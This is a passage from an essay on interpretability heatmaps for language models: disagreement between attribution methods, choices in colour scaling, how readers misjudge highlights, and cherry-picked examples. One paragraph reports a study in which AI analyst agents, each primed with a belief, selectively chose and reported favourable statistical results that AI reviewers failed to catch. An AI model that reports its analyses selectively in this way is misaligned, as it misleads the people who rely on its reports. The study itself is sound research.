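| LIME, versions close to the original favoured | −2.77 | −0.27 |
| LIME, all versions equal | −1.75 | +0.75 |
| Shapley values | −1.75 | +0.75 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from neither word | −1.75 | +0.75 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from "good" alone | −3 | 0 |
| LRP, threshold ignored | −1.75 | +0.75 |
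| LRP, threshold counted | −3 | −0.5 |

### What a missing word is

Hiding a word is harder than the example assumed. Deleting it moves its neighbours together and often leaves an ungrammatical sentence. Replacing it with a special token, such as the padding used to fill up short texts, keeps the other words in position but may produce an input unlike anything in the model's training data. For integrated gradients, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a vector of zeros. The paper acknowledges that this is not a valid input, but justifies the choice by arguing that unimportant words tend to end up with short vectors during training.

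Hiding a word can also change how the model uses the other words. Camburu and colleagues describe a toy model that scores only a beer's smell and links each opinion word to the nearest aspect of the beer. It gives "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell" a score of −0.3, only because of "peculiar". But when "Tastes" is hidden, the model links "horrible" to "smell". The Shapley values are −0.14 for "horrible" and −0.13 for "peculiar", so a heatmap would colour both about equally, although the model doesn't use "horrible" to score the actual sentence.

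One alternative is to fill the gap with words that could plausibly stand there and average the outputs. Sarpong and Commey describe a dispute about this in the wider literature on Shapley values. Critics say that using plausible replacements mixes up what the model uses with what merely tends to occur together in the data. Supporters reply that arbitrary replacements test the model on inputs it would never receive. Both objections are fair, and I see no neutral choice for text that avoids them both.

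Another problem with integrated gradients is that most points on its path correspond to no word. In *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, Murphy and Shrestha (2026) tested the method on simple functions of two variables, moving a small bump in the function while keeping the input fixed. The scores changed substantially when the bump crossed the line between baseline and input, even though it was far from the input. Their experiments don't include text, but a language model's behaviour on vectors that match no word could affect its heatmaps in the same way.

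### How far methods disagree in practice

In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) compared attribution methods on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads in both directions. They used two datasets of film reviews, two of sentence pairs where the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other, and one of questions that may be duplicates. They randomly sampled 500 inputs from each test set for each of three separately trained copies of the model.

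For every input, they ranked all the tokens by score and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of token pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means the rankings are identical. A τ of 0.10 means they agree on 55% of pairs, compared with 50% for random rankings.

Besides LIME and integrated gradients, the comparison included DeepLIFT, which traces differences from a reference input back through the network. It also included two methods that approximate Shapley values: Grad-SHAP, which builds on integrated gradients, and Deep-SHAP, which builds on DeepLIFT. The table gives the average τ for SST-2, a dataset of single sentences from film reviews, and SNLI, one of the sentence-pair datasets.

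| Methods compared | DistilBERT, SST-2 | DistilBERT, SNLI | BiLSTM, SST-2 | BiLSTM, SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.22 |

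On DistilBERT, the only pairs of methods that scored above 0.3 on any of the five datasets were pairs where one method builds on the other. Attention rollout averaged between 0.05 and 0.27 against the attribution methods. The BiLSTM scores were much higher on film reviews, but today's language models are transformers like DistilBERT.

Jain and Wallace based part of their argument on how well attention agrees with attribution methods. Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop judging attention this way. If the attribution methods don't agree with one another, attention's disagreement with them is little evidence against it. Neely and colleagues recommend checking explanations against human intuition for the task, which seems to me a weaker suggestion because it rewards plausibility.

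Low correlations can exaggerate the disagreement a reader would see. In one film-review sentence, nearly all the methods highlighted "technically" and the heatmaps looked much alike, yet the average Kendall's τ was only 0.01. This is because τ gives the order of the many pale words as much weight as the order of the few dark ones.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) therefore also looked at the top of the rankings. They first interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into disagreements between explanations. Most said they looked at the top features, and 19 counted a difference in sign as a disagreement, which would include the two colours of "good".

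They then applied six methods to a recurrent network that sorts news sentences by topic, and compared each method's 11 highest-ranked words, about a quarter of an average sentence. For most pairs of methods, less than 10% of these words held the same position in both rankings. Agreement was higher when position was ignored, with gradient and gradient times input sharing 61% of their top words.

In a separate study with crime-risk data, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who had used such tools. In 86% of responses, participants relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. An author who runs six methods can therefore cherry-pick from six heatmaps of every sentence, with no accepted rule for choosing among them.

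### Whether methods ought to agree

A common reply is that the methods compute different quantities, so their scores need not match. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each input half the credit. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives all the credit to the second input, the only one that differs from the baseline. Both results are correct for their own baseline. Sarpong and Commey advise researchers to check that two methods explain the same output, use the same units and baseline, and have small approximation errors before calling a difference a real disagreement.

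Camburu and colleagues argue that one prediction can have more than one correct explanation. In their "good" and "nice" example, "nice" alone is enough to produce the prediction of 0.7, so one correct explanation contains only that word. The Shapley values, 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good", are also correct, because they reflect what the model would do if "nice" were missing. The two explanations together are better than either alone because they show that the model uses "good" only when "nice" is missing.

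I think the reply is right about "not good", but it can't explain all the disagreement that Neely and colleagues found. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are both meant to approximate Shapley values, but on DistilBERT their correlation was 0.04 for single film-review sentences, so at least one of them must often approximate those values poorly. Sarpong and Commey note that we can expect DeepLIFT and integrated gradients to match only in simple networks, without attention or connections that skip layers. Transformers have both, which may partly explain the disagreement.

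The reply also limits what anyone who prints a heatmap can claim. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) points out that if methods measure different things, results from one method can't support a claim about explanations in general. It likens such a claim to reporting statistical significance without naming the test. An author making the output claim therefore has to state the baseline as well as the output and the eligible words.

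### Scores for generated text

A sentiment classifier produces one number to explain, but a language model that writes a 200-token answer makes 200 predictions. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) treats each prediction as a classification over the whole vocabulary, so any attribution method for classifiers can be applied. This gives 200 heatmaps, each covering one more token than the last.

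To get a single heatmap, one can explain the probability of the whole answer. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses the sum

Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt and yₜ is token t of the answer. The answer stays exactly as the model wrote it. With leave-one-out, for instance, one would hide a word of the prompt, feed the same answer back in and record how much less likely it had become.

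That procedure measures how much a word supports an existing answer, but it cannot show what the model would have written without the word. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) argues that Shapley values have no well-founded theory for open-ended generation, and that gradient methods need a standard output format or a correct answer. Fixing the answer gives these methods something to score against, but the scores then apply only to that answer.

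Even for a single token, an attribution method can explain any of several numbers. A model first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible token. It then converts the logits into probabilities, so a token's probability, unlike its logit, also depends on the scores of the alternatives. Nguyen used integrated gradients to explain the logit, the probability and the logarithm of the probability of the same token, and compared the resulting rankings of the prompt's words. The rank correlations were between 0.47 and 0.62.

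The model's own earlier words can receive much of the colour, as in the French translation of "The dog is black". Li and colleagues saw this in 2015 in a network trained to repeat its input. When it was about to write "boring", the gradients were larger on the words it had just written, "plot" and "is", than on "boring" in the input. Nguyen warns that this could lead someone investigating a false statement in a summary to wrongly rule out the source document.

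Some tokens receive a large share of the attribution without carrying any content. In Nguyen's experiment with short factual questions, 36% of the attribution went to the markers that format a conversation, more than to the question itself, and much of it fell on the opening token, an attention sink. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* leaves punctuation and formatting markers out of its scores to reduce noise. This makes the heatmap cleaner, but readers need to know what was left out, since the omitted tokens may have the largest share of the attribution.

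Many tools that trace an answer back to a source text score whole sentences rather than individual tokens. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is too coarse for someone checking a particular number, year or name. Its method combines Shapley values with a search through a precomputed store of the context, and it improved token-level accuracy by 11 to 23% over earlier methods.

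Finer units cost more. Take a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 200, with scores for the prompt only:

| Method | One heatmap for the whole answer | One heatmap per answer token |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 backward pass | 200 backward passes |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 backward passes | 10,000 backward passes |
| Leave-one-out | 1,000 runs | the same 1,000 runs |
| LIME, 1,000 samples | 1,000 runs | the same 1,000 runs |

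A backward pass computes the gradients of one output, so gradient methods need a separate pass to explain each answer token separately. They also require access to the inside of the model, which companies with closed models rarely give to outsiders. Leave-one-out and LIME need no extra runs for separate answer tokens, because each run yields the probabilities of all 200. Exact Shapley values would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ runs for a prompt of 1,000 units. If the prompt has 40 sentences and is scored by sentence, leave-one-out needs only 40 runs, but exact Shapley values still need about a trillion.

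Computing budgets limit how many inputs researchers can examine. Nguyen used 120 of the 3,610 questions in the dataset, with answers of at most 16 tokens, and gives this as the reason. One experiment that varied the number of steps in integrated gradients used only 60 questions.

That experiment tested completeness, the requirement that the scores add up to the change in output between baseline and input. It used a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. The typical gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output was 56% of that change with 20 steps, 121% with 50, and 47% with 200. The model switches abruptly between sub-networks along the path, and gradients don't capture these jumps. When Nguyen held the choice of sub-networks fixed, the gap was 37% with 50 steps and 17% with 200.

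The scores were still useful for ranking tokens. For 91% of the answer tokens tested, removing tokens in order of their scores lowered the output faster than removing them in random order. How far the scores were from adding up correlated only weakly with the quality of the ranking (−0.26). So completeness, one of the main advantages claimed for integrated gradients and Shapley values, is a poor guide to whether a heatmap has highlighted the right words.

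Some researchers think that generated text needs new attribution methods. Pramanik and Bastian (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue that most existing methods rely on linear approximations, which miss how words interact as a model generates text. Their method adds second derivatives, which measure how the gradient itself changes, and a measure of the information lost when a token is hidden. They report that it beats existing methods on both faithfulness and agreement with human annotations, though the latter concerns only plausibility.

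## How scores are drawn and how readers interpret them

A program draws a heatmap by turning attention weights or attribution scores into colours. An author can change how it does this without changing the model or the attribution method. For example, Inseq, a toolkit for explaining models that generate text, lets users set the minimum and maximum of the colour range. Settings like these can make a result look stronger or weaker than it is, and readers introduce further distortions when they interpret the colours.

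### Turning scores into colours

Gradient methods give a number for every entry of a word's vector, and the software has to combine these numbers into one score per word. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares two ways to do this, the mean and the L2 norm (the length of the vector that the numbers form). A word with the numbers 0.3 and −0.3 scores 0 under the mean and stays white, but it scores 0.42 under the norm and gets a colour. The norm is never negative, so it cannot show whether a word raised or lowered the output.

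Drawing the heatmap can also remove the sign of a score. In one model that scored the phrase "not good" −1, the Shapley values were −1.75 for "not" and +0.75 for "good". If the heatmap shows signs, "not" is dark blue and "good" is a paler red. If it shows absolute values, both words have the same colour and "not" is darker. If it discards negative scores, "not" stays white, and "good" seems to be the only word that mattered in a phrase the model scored as negative. In research on image models, *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) takes absolute values, while *LibraGrad* (2024) discards negative scores because it focuses on positive contributions.

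The program then has to decide which score gets the full colour. Suppose that the three words of one sentence score 0.02, 0.01 and 0.03, and those of another score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9:

| Scores | Divided by the sentence's own maximum | Divided by 0.9, the maximum of both sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.67, 0.33, 1.00 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.03 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.67, 0.33, 1.00 | 0.67, 0.33, 1.00 |

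When each sentence has its own color scale, the two heatmaps are identical, even though the scores in the first sentence are thirty times smaller. On a common scale, the first sentence is almost white. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) recommends a common scale for this reason and shows the difference by drawing one image explanation with four scalings.

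Another method, min-max scaling, subtracts the lowest score before dividing by the range. It turns 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 into 0, 0.5 and 1, so a word can appear white even if its score is nearly the same as the darkest word's. Wood, Karakuş and Eyüpoğlu (2026), in *Evaluating classification and explainability in multimodal petrographic image analysis*, scaled each of their heatmaps of rock samples separately this way. They warn in the caption that readers can't compare intensities between panels.

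Software defaults differ too. The explanation library Interpreto normalises the size of the scores for display unless the user switches this off, according to its documentation (for-sight-ai, *Visualizations*). DIANNA, another explanation library, uses a fixed range from −1 to 1. A fixed range makes sentences comparable, but a sentence with small scores can look blank even if the differences between its words are real.

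A single extreme score can make the rest of a heatmap look faint. For the head that gives 0.80 to an attention sink and 0.10 to its strongest word, dividing by the maximum leaves that word with an eighth of the full colour. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that outliers can make everything look about equally important. The usual remedy is clipping, which lowers every score above a limit to that limit. With a limit of 0.10, the word and the sink get the same colour, even though the sink has eight times the weight.

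Image researchers often set the limit at the 99th percentile. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) also flattens everything below the 80th percentile to make the map look better. Such rules don't work well for text. The top 1% of an image of 224 by 224 pixels is about 500 pixels, but the top 1% of a 20-word sentence is less than one word. Flattening everything below the 80th percentile would leave only four of those words with any colour, and the other sixteen would seem to have had no effect on the model's output.

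Even the meaning of red and blue varies. In the latest documentation of DIANNA, the default colours run from blue for low scores to red for high ones, as in SHAP. In the version marked stable, the default runs from red for low scores to blue for high ones. Updating the software can therefore swap the colours in a sentence even if its scores stay the same.

The last choice is how to score a word that the model reads in pieces. A word whose three pieces score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gets 0.6 if the program adds them up, 0.2 if it takes the mean and 0.3 if it takes the maximum. A one-piece word with a score of 0.4 in the same sentence would be darker than it under the mean and the maximum, but lighter under the sum. Summing preserves the total, which suits methods whose scores add up to the change in output, such as Shapley values. It also tends to favour rare words, because they usually have more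 pieces. The toolkit's paper, *Inseq* (2023), calls this kind of aggregation "fundamental but often overlooked".

*Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps* (2026) also has to choose how to combine token maps for phrases such as "Leonardo da Vinci", where each token has its own map of a painting. The paper uses the mean because it gave the most coherent maps in an informal look at some examples. That is a reasonable way to get a readable figure, but coherence is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

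Merging subword scores can also hide the most informative part of a word. Turkish usually expresses negation with a suffix, and in *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (2026) the negating pieces receive high scores. If the whole word had a single colour, readers couldn't tell whether the score came from the stem or the negation.

An author can draw one sentence in 36 ways from the same set of scores just by combining three treatments of the sign, two kinds of scaling, clipping or no clipping, and three ways to merge word pieces. Some of these drawings would look the same, but a reader can't reconstruct the scores from the figure unless the author reports these steps.

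### How readers misread the colours

Readers can misjudge a heatmap even when it is drawn correctly. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from online reviews, with the words shaded in red. The crowdworkers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, from 1 to 7, giving 7,500 ratings in total. The shades were random, so a word's colour had no systematic connection to its length or meaning.

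The shade had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should. But ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, then fell. Schuff and colleagues suspect that the initial rise comes from the larger patch of colour behind a longer word. Words in long sentences received lower ratings, and ratings rose gradually over the session.

Participants also rated emotionally strong words higher than the shade alone would explain. They seem to have partly judged which words would have mattered to them rather than to the model. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they couldn't see why it would be important. This bias favours heatmaps like the "waste" one over those that correctly show a model relying on punctuation.

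The participants also judged shades relative to one another. One saw four levels of red in a sentence, ranked the word being rated third, and so gave it a 3. A word's rating fell when other words in the sentence were darker, even if its own shade stayed the same. Using the same color scale for every sentence therefore only partly solves the problem, because readers may still compare shades within each sentence.

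Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment twice, first with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model, then with 60 new participants and real scores from integrated gradients. Word length distorted the ratings in all three experiments. Sentence length and the upward drift affected them only in the first two, so some of these effects may depend on the setting.

The third experiment also tested two remedies. Drawing a bar for each word instead of colouring its background eliminated the effect of word length. Adjusting the shades in advance to compensate for the predicted errors eliminated the drift. Most of the other distortions remained, including the effect of darker words elsewhere in the sentence, which the researchers had expected the bars to reduce.

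Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, looked more closely at adjacent words. Their 100 participants rated words in 150 Wikipedia sentences, again for a model that supposedly checked facts. Sixty-four participants saw random shades, and the other 36 saw shades based on SHAP scores, which were divided by 0.405, the highest score in the data.

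When the shades were random, the rating of a moderately shaded word moved towards the shade of the word on its left if the two formed a phrase, as in "New York". If the neighbouring words were unrelated, the rating moved away from their shades. When the shades showed SHAP scores, the effects within phrases came from the word on the right instead. Jacovi and colleagues present these results as proof that such effects exist in one common setting, and they question whether explanations should colour single words at all. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes an alternative that scores interactions between phrases of several words.

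### When the highlights are random

In both of these studies, participants only had to read a score off a colour. Rahimi and Jain (2022), in *Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments*, tested whether people notice when highlights are meaningless. They ran ten product and restaurant reviews through a sentiment model that was about 95% accurate on its test data. They highlighted the five words with the highest gradient scores in five of the reviews, and random words from outside the top five in the rest. The 56 participants saw each review with the model's verdict and said whether the highlighted words strongly suggested that verdict.

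On average, the participants accepted 4.02 of the five real explanations. They rejected only 2.41 of the five random ones, which means they accepted slightly more than half. Their total score was 6.43 out of 10, where coin flips would average 5. Rahimi and Jain suspect that people saw the verdict and then thought up a reason the highlighted words might support it.

Because the verdicts were probably correct in most cases, some survey participants may have been agreeing with the verdict rather than the highlights. The survey also used only five random explanations, so a few that happened to highlight suitable words could have changed the result noticeably.

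A larger experiment measured how people responded to random highlights. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked crowdworkers to tell genuine reviews of Chicago hotels from fake ones written by people who had only imagined a stay. Each version of the task had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews. Participants without help were right 51.1% of the time, about the same as guessing, while the model was right 87% of the time.

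Participants who saw the model's verdict with a heatmap of its ten most important words followed the verdict in 78.7% of cases. When the same number of words were highlighted at random, they followed it in 73.4% of cases, still significantly more often than when they saw the verdict alone. The real heatmap therefore increased trust more than the random one, but part of the increase came from highlighting any words at all.

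Participants were also right more often with the real heatmap (72.5%) than when they saw only the verdict (61.9%). Nearly all of this improvement could have come from greater trust in general, because following an accurate model more often makes people right more often. Someone who followed it in 78.7% of cases, without being able to tell when it was wrong, would be right about 71.2% of the time (0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13). Participants did follow correct verdicts more often than incorrect ones, but this difference was statistically significant with the random heatmap and not with the real one.

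### When highlights help

Highlights have helped readers in other experiments, sometimes because they revealed the model's answer. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) used the same hotel reviews, again with 80 people per version, and gave everyone a short tutorial first. Without further help, participants were right about 60% of the time. Blue highlights that showed only how important a word was did not significantly improve accuracy. Red highlights for words associated with fake reviews and green for words associated with genuine ones raised accuracy to about 70%.

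The model in this experiment was linear, so it added up a weight for each word and based its prediction on the total. A reader could therefore guess the prediction by comparing the amounts of red and green. Lai and Tan had left the sign out of their earlier heatmaps to avoid revealing the prediction. In the later study, showing the prediction alongside the red and green highlights brought no significant further gain, which fits the idea that the colours had already revealed it.

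A fairer test of understanding is whether people can predict what the model will do with a new input. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) ran such a test in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, with 64 participants and an image classifier. The participants predicted whether the classifier would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 pictures. For every picture they could study 12 similar examples, half of which the classifier had got wrong. Participants who saw heatmaps of the examples were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.045), and the researchers called the help "very limited".

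Alqaraawi and colleagues also review earlier experiments with text. In one, participants used highlighted words to choose which of two classifiers would work better on new data. They chose well, but the experiment had no comparison group without explanations. In another, players of a trivia game decided faster whether to trust a system's answer when the system highlighted matching words in the question and the answer. In a third, people tried a system that judged the mood of their own writing. They saw from the highlights that it relied on individual words and ignored the context, and they became disillusioned with it, although its word weights were fairly accurate.

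The readers in these studies had more information than a single finished figure provides. They could compare examples, see mistakes, try their own text or use what they knew about the subject. The text models were also simple, so highlighted words could describe them fairly completely. Rahimi and Jain's participants, however, had only a verdict and five words for each review. Readers who see a showcased example in a paper have similarly limited information.

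### Highlighted answers from language models

More recent experiments test whether explanations help people check a language model's answers. In *HoT*, short for "highlighted chain of thought", Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models mark the key facts in a question and the places in their answer that used them, with matching colours linking the two. The models generated these highlights while writing the answer, so the highlights are not attribution scores, but readers face a similar task.

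The study had 63 students judge whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct, with at most two minutes for each. Each student checked ten answers, either all with highlights or all without.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Right judgements when the model was correct | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Right judgements when the model was wrong | 54.8% | 72.2% |

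Highlights made the students faster and more inclined to accept an answer, which helps when the answer is correct but does harm when it isn't. Judging by these averages, highlights improve overall accuracy only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time, though this threshold is uncertain because the students varied widely. Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are usually right more often than wrong, and they estimate a net benefit on real datasets. But someone checking answers for errors would have caught fewer of them with highlights.

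Explanations in prose have a similar effect. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 participants in which explanations increased reliance on correct and incorrect answers alike. People relied less on incorrect answers when the response came with sources or when its explanation contradicted itself, both of which give the reader something to check.

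Colour can also show how confident the model is, rather than which words it used. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites a laboratory study in which confidence highlighting helped users catch errors. It also cites another study in which marking uncertain tokens reduced overreliance, but often slowed people down and did not reliably improve their judgement of when to rely on the model.

### Whether looking is enough

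A heatmap can look wrong to readers even when it is faithful to the model. The linear model for hotel reviews treats "Chicago" as a sign of a fake review, apparently because people who invent a stay tend to name the city rather than specific places. Highlighting "Chicago" is faithful because the model adds a weight for that word. But when Lai and colleagues interviewed 12 students who had studied such examples, all of them were confused about why the words indicated a real or fake review, and they made up reasons to help themselves remember. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025), all eight participants were also confused when they saw only the predictive words. Some ignored the highlights, and others invented explanations unrelated to what the model did.

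An unfaithful explanation can also look right. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a study in which users who saw answers in isolation rated those with unfaithful explanations as no less trustworthy than those with genuine ones. The study used explanations by language models rather than heatmaps, but a heatmap reader would need to make a similar comparison.

Most of the heatmap experiments set an easier task, because random highlights often fall on words that make no sense as reasons. Rahimi and Jain's participants still did only moderately better than chance. A merely plausible heatmap colours words that do make sense, so readers have even fewer clues to judge it by. They can see whether a heatmap matches their expectations, but they can hardly tell whether it is faithful just by looking at it.

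Seeing several heatmaps of the same input helps readers only a little. Wood and colleagues applied five methods to the same images of rock grains and got visibly different maps, so the maps could not all be equally good guides to which regions mattered most. They then removed regions from 30 other images in the order given by each method. They could not show that this affected the model's output more than removing regions at random for any of the methods. With only 30 images, they could have missed a modest difference, but readers could not tell from the heatmaps alone which method to trust.

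## How examples are selected and what selection does to the evidence

Readers can rarely tell from a heatmap alone whether it is faithful, so they need to know how the author selected it. The same figure is fairly strong evidence if the author chose the sentence in advance, but almost none if it was the best of fifty. Many papers have offered little other evidence. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review of work on explainable AI from 2014 to 2020, found that 33% of papers evaluated their explanations only with anecdotal evidence, though this share fell over the period.

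### Where an author can choose

After seeing the results, an author can still choose the input, the layer, head or neuron, the attribution method, the baseline, the random seed and the model, and whether to leave out the model's mistakes.

The most obvious choice is which input to show. Rocktäschel, Grefenstette and colleagues trained recurrent networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention* (2015), they say they "hand-picked" their attention heatmaps from ten randomly drawn sentence pairs for each model. They printed seven of the ten heatmaps for the model that computes new weights for every word of the second sentence, so readers know that only three are missing. One of the seven shows attention failing because the two sentences were unrelated.

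Leaving out the model's mistakes is harder to notice, because the remaining examples can still be chosen at random. In *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding* (2017), Lin, Feng and colleagues trained a network to predict the star ratings of Yelp reviews. For the heatmaps, they randomly selected one-star and five-star reviews from those whose rating the model predicted with a confidence above 0.8. This excluded all two-, three- and four-star reviews, and any review where the model's confidence was 0.8 or lower.

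Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of its inputs, and its heatmaps highlight a sensible word for 90% of the inputs it gets right and 30% of the inputs it gets wrong. The hit rate, the share of inputs whose heatmap shows the claimed pattern, is 78% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3). A reader who sees only correct predictions would estimate it at 90%.

An author can also choose among the heads of a transformer or the memory cells of a recurrent network. Karpathy and colleagues reported results for 66 networks and chose their interpretable cells from the best ones. Choosing networks by prediction error would be harmless, because the error doesn't depend on how the coloured text looks.

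An author can also produce more versions of each heatmap by changing the attribution method or the baseline. With integrated gradients, for example, changing only the baseline can make "good" in "not good" either red or white.

A random seed is a number that determines a program's random choices, such as the initial settings of a network or the words that LIME hides. *Paths Explored, Paths Omitted, Paths Obscured* (2019), a study of how people analyse data, notes that tuning the seed can drastically change machine-learning results.

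*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) gives an example from a neighbouring field, in which software writes short descriptions of what a feature, a pattern of activity inside a language model, responds to. For one feature of the model Apertus-8B, five random draws gave five descriptions, including "Biographical information, often including names" and "Specific names, places, or technical terms". Their simulation scores, which measure how well a description predicts the feature's activity, ranged from −0.47 to +0.53. The description with the highest simulation score scored lowest on a different measure, so an author could choose a favourable measure as well as a favourable draw.

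Researchers can even choose the model, because many models perform about equally well on the same data. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when someone searches such models for a desired explanation. Their 23 datasets were tables, not text. On each one, they trained a standard model and identified the feature with the highest average SHAP score. They then let software try other models for an hour and checked whether that feature was still among the top three in the models more accurate than the standard one.

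For about a third of the datasets, the software found no model that was more accurate and also pushed the feature out of the top three. For a similar share, almost all the more accurate models had different top features. In data on heart disease, some of the more accurate models reversed the apparent effect of a patient's height. When Sharma and colleagues searched for a particular explanation from the start, they found an acceptable model in only six minutes on average for the datasets where this was possible.

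Each choice multiplies the number of options, as *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out for experiments on language models. With fifty sentences, six attribution methods and five seeds, an author can make 1,500 heatmaps. If each can be drawn in 36 ways, the author has 54,000 figures to choose from, though many will look alike.

### The ordinary search for a clear figure

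Most of this selection does not require bad intent. An ordinary author needs a figure that fits into half a page, so they look through some sentences, skip the long and confusing ones, and stop at one that makes the point. They may never count how many heatmaps lacked the pattern. Deliberate cherry-picking differs in that the author knows most heatmaps lack the pattern and hides them.

*Textual Entailment with Structured Attentions and Composition* (2017) is unusually open about how its examples were chosen. The paper presents a network for the same task of judging sentence pairs, and calls random selection the "most convincing" way to choose examples. The researchers explain that they did not select randomly because most of the pairs the network classified correctly were trivial, many of the others required common knowledge, and finding an instructive pair at random took too long. They instead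 chose two pairs by hand, looking for ones that were general but not trivial.

Showing selected examples is a sensible way to illustrate how a network works, but it can mislead readers about how often the illustrated event happens. In one of the figure's two sentence pairs, people are sitting in front of a statue in the first sentence and in an auditorium in the second. With standard attention, the network matches "auditorium" to "sitting" and wrongly predicts that the second sentence follows from the first. With an improved form of attention, it matches "auditorium" to "statue" and predicts correctly. Over the whole test set, the improvement raised accuracy from 86.4% to 87.2%, a net gain of eight pairs in a thousand, which is probably less than someone who saw only the figure would expect.

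Statisticians call such decisions "researcher degrees of freedom", meaning the many choices about data and analysis that neither theory nor practical guidance settles. *Paths Explored, Paths Omitted, Paths Obscured* summarises the argument of Gelman and Loken, who compared these choices to a garden of forking paths. They argued that a researcher can reach a misleading result without fishing for it, by making each decision in light of the data. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* (2024) adds that the resulting over-optimism affects all types of analysis, including those without a hypothesis test.

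Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, could observe the process step by step because their analysts were AI agents that logged everything they tried. All the agents working on a question received the same data and the same request to analyse it rigorously. The only difference was a short paragraph that gave each agent a belief about the answer, and none was told to reach a particular result. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and reported one.

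In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap widened as they decided what to try next, and again when they chose which model to report. On one question, whether immigration affects support for the welfare state, an anti-immigration agent treated a negative estimate as a finding, while a pro-immigration agent attributed a very similar estimate to differences between countries and tried another model. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any relationship, opposing agents still reported different effects, though the gap was smaller.

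AI reviewers found no major methodological error in 86% of the 160 reports. The reviewers saw a summary of the chosen analysis, and nobody could have reconstructed the other 99 analyses from it. An analysis cost about $1.68 and took a quarter of an hour, so anyone can now run a search that might once have taken a researcher weeks.

The same thing can easily happen to someone who draws heatmaps. If "waste" is dark, the figure looks finished, but if a comma is dark, the author suspects a bug or the wrong layer and tries again. The author can also choose the claim after seeing the heatmap, taking a dark "waste" as evidence that the model picks out loaded words, or a dark "time" as evidence that it has learned the phrase "waste of time".

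In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), a position paper on how to study neural networks, Leavitt and Morcos warn that visual inspection leads to cherry-picking, "intentionally or unintentionally", of examples that over-emphasise certain properties. They compare visualisations to a Rorschach test, in which people interpret inkblots, because researchers may find their own biases confirmed in the visualisations. They also object that researchers too often assume, without checking, that individual examples represent the phenomenon they illustrate. They advise being more sceptical of a figure the more intuitive it feels.

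The other warning, from Neely and colleagues, is that attention heatmaps can be "particularly persuasive" when the examples are "(unintentionally) cherry-picked to fit a narrative". Neither paper measured how often authors do this or how much it misleads readers, but a simple calculation can show how much evidence authors can destroy by selecting examples.

### What three perfect figures are worth

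If a reader would expect exactly one word in a ten-word sentence to matter, a highlighter that marks one word at random has a one-in-ten chance of marking this "right" word. The highlighter uses no information from the model.

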